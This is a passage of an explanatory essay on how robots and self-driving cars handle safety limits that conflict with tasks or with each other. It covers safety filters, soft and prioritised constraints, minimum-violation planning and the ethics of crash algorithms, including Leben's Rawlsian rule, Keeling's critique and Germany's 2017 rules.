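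Safety limits don't always make a robot worse at its task. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to play a touchdown game on a field about five metres long. Each robot tries to reach the other's line first, and it loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

The team first trained a safety filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail. The filter changes a command only when the command looks unsafe. They then trained the robot to win with the filter switched on, and kept the same filter for the matches. For comparison, they used four other methods to train robots in safety and winning together, and tested each robot with and without the filter added afterwards.

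In simulation, the robot trained with the filter won 76.5% of its matches, and 90.0% of them were free of safety violations. The best of the other robots won 56.0%. Adding the filter to the other robots after training made them safer by as much as 22.4 percentage points but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points.

Adding the filter after training hurt performance more in a second game, where one robot attacked and the other defended. One comparison robot had trained in rounds that ended whenever it broke a safety rule. It won 68.1% of its matches without the filter and 46.0% with it, and the filter made it no safer. The robot that had trained with the filter won 77.5%. Wu and colleagues explain that robots trained without the filter keep proposing unsafe moves, so the filter keeps interrupting them. A robot that trains with the filter learns tactics that rarely trigger it.

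The attack-and-defence game also worked on a real robot against a human opponent, though with only ten trials in each role. The robot trained with the filter succeeded in 70% of its attacks and 70% of its defences. One of the other robots committed no safety violations in defence, but only because it wandered across the field without challenging the human, and it never stopped an attack.

This is good evidence against the assumption that a safety limit must make a robot less capable. It applies less well to the hospital. Breaking a safety rule in the game means losing, so safety and success mostly go together there, whereas the hospital robot can take the risky Route A and still deliver the medicine in 4 minutes.

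Wu and colleagues also prove that a perfect filter, one that blocks every unsafe action and leaves every safe one alone, doesn't make a robot's best strategy exploitable by an opponent who also plays safely. But the proof covers only safe strategies, so it leaves out any gains the robot gives up by not using an unsafe one.

Training can therefore remove the extra time that comes from handling a rule poorly, but it can't make Route B shorter. A better route can remove the remaining delay. Route E is as fast as Route A and has an injury score of 0.11. Once it is open, a slack of 0.01 is enough to eliminate the 17-minute delay from ranking injury first.

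## What to do when every option breaks a rule

Suppose the hospital caps injury, delay and disturbance at 0.20 each. None of its original four routes meets all three limits. Engineers call such a problem *infeasible*, and a program that searches for the best option within the limits returns an error. A robot on its charger can wait while someone changes the limits. But a car doing 15 metres per second keeps moving even if its planner finds no route, so its designers have to decide beforehand which limits the planner may relax.

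### Letting some limits give way

One repair is to make limits *soft*, so that the robot may exceed them at a penalty. If all three of the hospital's limits are soft, the penalties depend on how far each route goes over 0.20:

| Route | Injury excess | Delay excess | Disturbance excess | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| B | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.4900 |
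| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.0075 |
| D | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.1000 |

The robot takes Route A if the penalty is the plain sum of the excesses, and Route C if it is the sum of their squares, because C's excesses are all small. Like the soft injury cap, both penalties let the robot trade injury against delay again.

The other repair is to relax the limits in order of priority. In *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control*, Arnström and Garofalo (2025) start with the options that meet the top limit, keep those that exceed the second limit least, and continue down the list. With injury ranked first and delay second, the robot takes Route D, as it did under thresholded lexicographic ordering. If any options meet every limit, the method keeps exactly those. If none do, it still returns an answer as long as some option meets the top limit, so it makes sense for the top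 limit to be one the machine physically cannot break.

Arnström and Garofalo tested the method on a simulated car, ranking its limits in six levels. The mechanical limit on the steering angle came first, followed by limits on tyre slip to keep the car under control, staying on the road, and three obstacles in order of importance. The car could not meet all the obstacle limits at once, so it had to violate the lower-ranked ones, and changing the order of the obstacles changed its path. The controller found each answer within the 10 milliseconds available, but existing solvers for ranked problems could not.

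In this test, staying on the road outranked avoiding any obstacle. The paper's opening example instead ranks avoiding collisions above staying on the road. The algorithm works equally well with either order, so its speed doesn't correct a bad ranking.

### Minimum-violation planning

Many traffic rules concern a whole journey rather than a single moment. A car may leave its lane to pass an obstacle, for instance, but should then return. *Minimum-violation planning* scores how badly each possible path breaks each rule and looks for the path with the least serious violations.

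In an example by Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, a broken-down car blocks the lane. Avoiding collisions ranks first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. The planner rounds each violation to a whole number and combines them:

score = 32 × collision + 4 × lost progress + lane violation

| Path | Collision | Lost progress | Lane violation | Score |
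|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass without returning | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in the lane | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

Lost progress is at most 6 and the lane violation at most 3, so together they add at most 27 and cannot outweigh a collision. A single number can therefore express a strict ranking, as with the hospital's whole-number scores. The rounding also creates ties, so a car going 1 km/h over the speed limit can count the same as one going 0.5 km/h over.

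Halder and colleagues tested the method with 12 ranked rules on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios, and it took 0.38 seconds on average. The usual method, which optimises one rule at a time, took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. Where both methods found a solution, the quality was nearly identical. Both methods searched by random sampling, and the usual one had to discard every sample that did worse on a higher-ranked rule, so it might fail less often with a different kind of search. A time of 0.38 seconds is still slow for an emergency, since a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers almost 6 metres in that time.

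In these tests, the collision rule recorded only whether the car hit something. If every path ends in a collision, all of them score 1 on that rule, and the planner chooses between a gentle bump and a fatal crash using lower-ranked rules such as following distance. Halder and colleagues note that a designer can divide violations more finely. They also recommend that a safety operator or an automatic check approve any deliberate rule-breaking, with a collision-free emergency manoeuvre as the fallback, which is sensible when such a manoeuvre exists.

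### Safe now, stuck later

A robot can reach a point where every option breaks a rule without having broken any rule earlier. Suppose the hospital's robot enters an empty corridor just before stretchers come in from both ends. Entering was safe at the time, but soon every movement will block somebody.

*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) defines a *safe dead end* as an action that passes the immediate safety check but leaves the robot no chance of finishing its task safely. The paper studies robots controlled by a trained model that takes in camera images and an instruction. Whether an action is a dead end depends on what that model would do next, so a different controller might still finish the task safely.

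In the simplest version of their ideal rule, the robot multiplies the probability its model gives an action by the chance of finishing safely afterwards. Suppose the model gives one movement a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, and the chances of finishing safely after them are 0 and 0.5. The products are 0 and 0.15, so the robot should take the second movement, even though the first has the higher probability under the model.

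A robot can rarely calculate those chances while it is working. The practical method uses clues such as recent failed attempts, and usually reconsiders an action only if it repeats one that failed or led to a collision. In six simulated settings where robots had to find, pick up or fetch objects, the method reduced the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, and success rates stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original model's. A method that evaluated only the next movement reduced the safety cost further, but its success rate fell by 3.5 to 20.3 points, and its runs were shorter.

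It is less clear how much of the improvement came from considering the future. When Nguyen and colleagues removed only the term that estimates future prospects, results were worse in most settings but better in one. In a separate exploratory test, the robot could simulate several continuations at one early decision. The share of runs it finished with no safety cost rose from 27.9% to 30.2%, while its overall success rate stayed the same. Foresight seems to help, but it did not eliminate most of the unsafe runs.

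### When someone will be hurt

In an unavoidable crash, the competing objectives can be different people's safety. Suppose a car is about to collide with a cyclist, and each possible manoeuvre gives the passenger and the cyclist these invented probabilities of serious injury:

| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Cyclist | Total | Higher risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in the lane | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
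| Brake and scrape the barrier | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Steer without braking | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0 |

A car that minimises total harm brakes in its lane, which causes 0.65 serious injuries on average. A car that protects whoever is worst off scrapes the barrier, which lowers the cyclist's risk by 0.10 and raises the passenger's by 0.30 compared with braking. A car that only equalises risk steers without braking, which is worse for both people than scraping the barrier.

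The philosopher Derek Leben defends protecting the worst-off person in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). His algorithm estimates each person's probability of survival under each action and applies leximin to these probabilities, starting with the worst-off person. If two actions tie at every step of the comparison, it chooses between them at random. Like Rawls, Leben argues that self-interested people would agree to such a rule if they didn't know who they would be, which here means who they would be in the crash.

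Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through a case with one passenger and four pedestrians. If the car brakes, it hits the pedestrians, who each have a 5% chance of survival. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 1% chance. Everyone else has a 99% chance in either case. Leben's algorithm brakes, because the lowest chance of survival is then 5% rather than 1%. Braking kills 3.81 people on average, compared with 1.03 for swerving.

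Another philosopher, Geoff Keeling, rejects Leben's algorithm. One of his arguments relies on a principle, related to the continuity axiom, that a much better gamble remains better after adding a small enough chance of the worst outcome. Suppose there are a million pedestrians instead of four, and each has a 99% chance of survival if the car swerves. Someone who might be any of the people involved has only about a one-in-a-million chance of being the passenger. The algorithm still makes the car brake, which leaves almost everyone with a 5% chance of survival.

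Keeling also points out that Rawls's bargainers distribute basic goods, things that anyone would want whatever their plans. Survival is such a good, but it isn't obvious that a *probability* of survival is one. The difference matters because leximin saves the larger group when it is certain who will live. In the case with four pedestrians, braking would leave four dead and swerving one. The worst-off person dies either way, so the rule moves on to the next-worst-off, who survives only if the car swerves. When the algorithm uses probabilities instead, it sacrifices the four only because two survival estimates differ by four percentage points.

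Leben responds to the complaint about extra deaths by arguing that any rule gives counterintuitive results if a car follows it consistently. Leben also argues in *Ethics for Robots* that engineers should judge such algorithms by how well they solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested beings, instead of copying human moral psychology. That is a fair reason not to treat our first reactions as decisive. But Keeling's continuity argument is about what self-interested people would agree to, so it applies on Leben's own terms, and I think it succeeds.

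### A planner that combines the principles

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, put several of these principles into one planner. It estimates the harm of a possible collision from the masses, speeds, angle and area of impact, using US crash records. It ignores property damage and personal characteristics such as age. A person's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm. If some paths keep risk below a set maximum, the planner chooses among those, weighing risk against comfort and progress. If none does, it drops comfort and progress and minimises a weighted sum of risk terms:

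- the average risk to everyone involved
- the average difference between people's risks
- the greatest possible harm to anyone, however unlikely
- a deduction for risk to people who are responsible for the danger

If a collision is certain, each injury probability in the cyclist example is both a risk and a harm. With equal weights, no deduction for responsibility and the simplest form of the third term, the totals are 1.475 for braking in the lane, 1.075 for scraping the barrier and 1.100 for steering without braking. The car scrapes the barrier because that option has the lowest total. But if the weight on equality rises from 1 to 1.2, the car steers without braking, which is worse for both people than scraping the barrier. Whoever sets the weights needs to test for such results or remove dominated options first.

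Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which considered only the car's own risk, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Among the 100 highest risks to each group, those to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were much lower under their planner, while those to the car were similar. The crash results were less conclusive. The calculated harm to other road users was similar under both planners, which the researchers attributed to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. They also left out responsibility, because the simulated road users didn't react to the car.

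*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) adds similar terms for average risk, equality and severe outcomes to a system that learns to drive. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) raises a problem with how planners estimate risk. They calculate everyone's risk from the car's point of view, but a pedestrian who cannot tell what the car will do may face a different risk. The study found that the risks generally differ. A car that accounted for other people's perspectives drove more cautiously when they would find its actions hard to predict.

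Geisslinger and colleagues leave it to society to set the weights and the maximum risk. Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, argue that such decisions must rest on commitments that all reasonable citizens share, since the law cannot legitimately depend on a single moral doctrine. They take this requirement from Rawls's later work, so someone can agree with Rawls without wanting cars to use maximin.

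### The German rules

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 rules in 2017. They give human life priority over other interests, so a car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. When an accident is unavoidable, the car may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission also forbade offsetting victims against one another, though it said general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who create traffic risks may not sacrifice people who have no part in them.

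These rules rank people strictly above property but do not rank one person's life above another's. In the cyclist example, it is unclear whether a manufacturer who programs the car to brake is reducing injuries in general, which may be acceptable, or offsetting the cyclist against the passenger.

Germany's 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving adopts some of the commission's rules. It requires a system for avoiding accidents that gives human life the highest priority, and it forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics. But it doesn't repeat the commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another, so it leaves open whether a car may steer towards one person to save five.

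Surveys give less guidance on this than people often suppose, because answers can change with the options offered. The Moral Machine experiment collected 40 million answers about imaginary crashes in which participants had to choose whom to save. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, discusses a smaller study that also let people choose equal treatment. The share who preferred to save people of high social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%. A recent book reports that 81.6% of participants still preferred to save more lives, but Hölzer writes that the book seems to have reversed the figures and that 81.6% preferred equal treatment.

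Current cars cannot reliably detect age or social status, and cannot always count the people in front of them. Hölzer therefore recommends braking, rather than swerving, as the default in a crash. Braking usually reduces the force of a collision without endangering anyone else. But this default doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because small children are harder for sensors to detect, so a car may brake later for them.

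### Sharing everyday risk

A common reply to all these cases is that they will hardly ever happen. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, calls this the "Not Going to Happen Argument" and rejects it. Others look for the real dilemmas in normal driving. Keeling describes one in which a car approaching a crossing must decide how hard to brake when a pedestrian might step out. An expert quoted in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) says that a car merging or crossing an intersection should adjust its driving to protect both its occupants and more vulnerable people.

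Small choices like this add up. Suppose a million cars each pass ten cyclists a day, or 3.65 billion passes a year. Moving 20 centimetres closer to the cyclist, and away from oncoming traffic, might raise the cyclist's chance of serious injury by one in a billion and lower the passenger's by half as much. Over a year, that would seriously injure nearly four more cyclists and about two fewer passengers, although no single pass looks like a dilemma. A planner that minimised only its passengers' risk would still move closer, unlike one that minimised total harm.

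The reply is therefore right that everyday driving deserves more attention than it gets, but crash cases still matter. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner uses the same risk terms in both, so the weights a designer chooses for passing cyclists also determine what the car does when a collision is certain, even if the designer never thinks about crashes.

Someone who cycles to work and takes a driverless taxi home bears this everyday risk but also benefits from the cars, so they might agree to a rule that minimises total harm. A child who walks to school and never uses a driverless car is more like the visitor in the hospital corridor, and has no such reason to agree.
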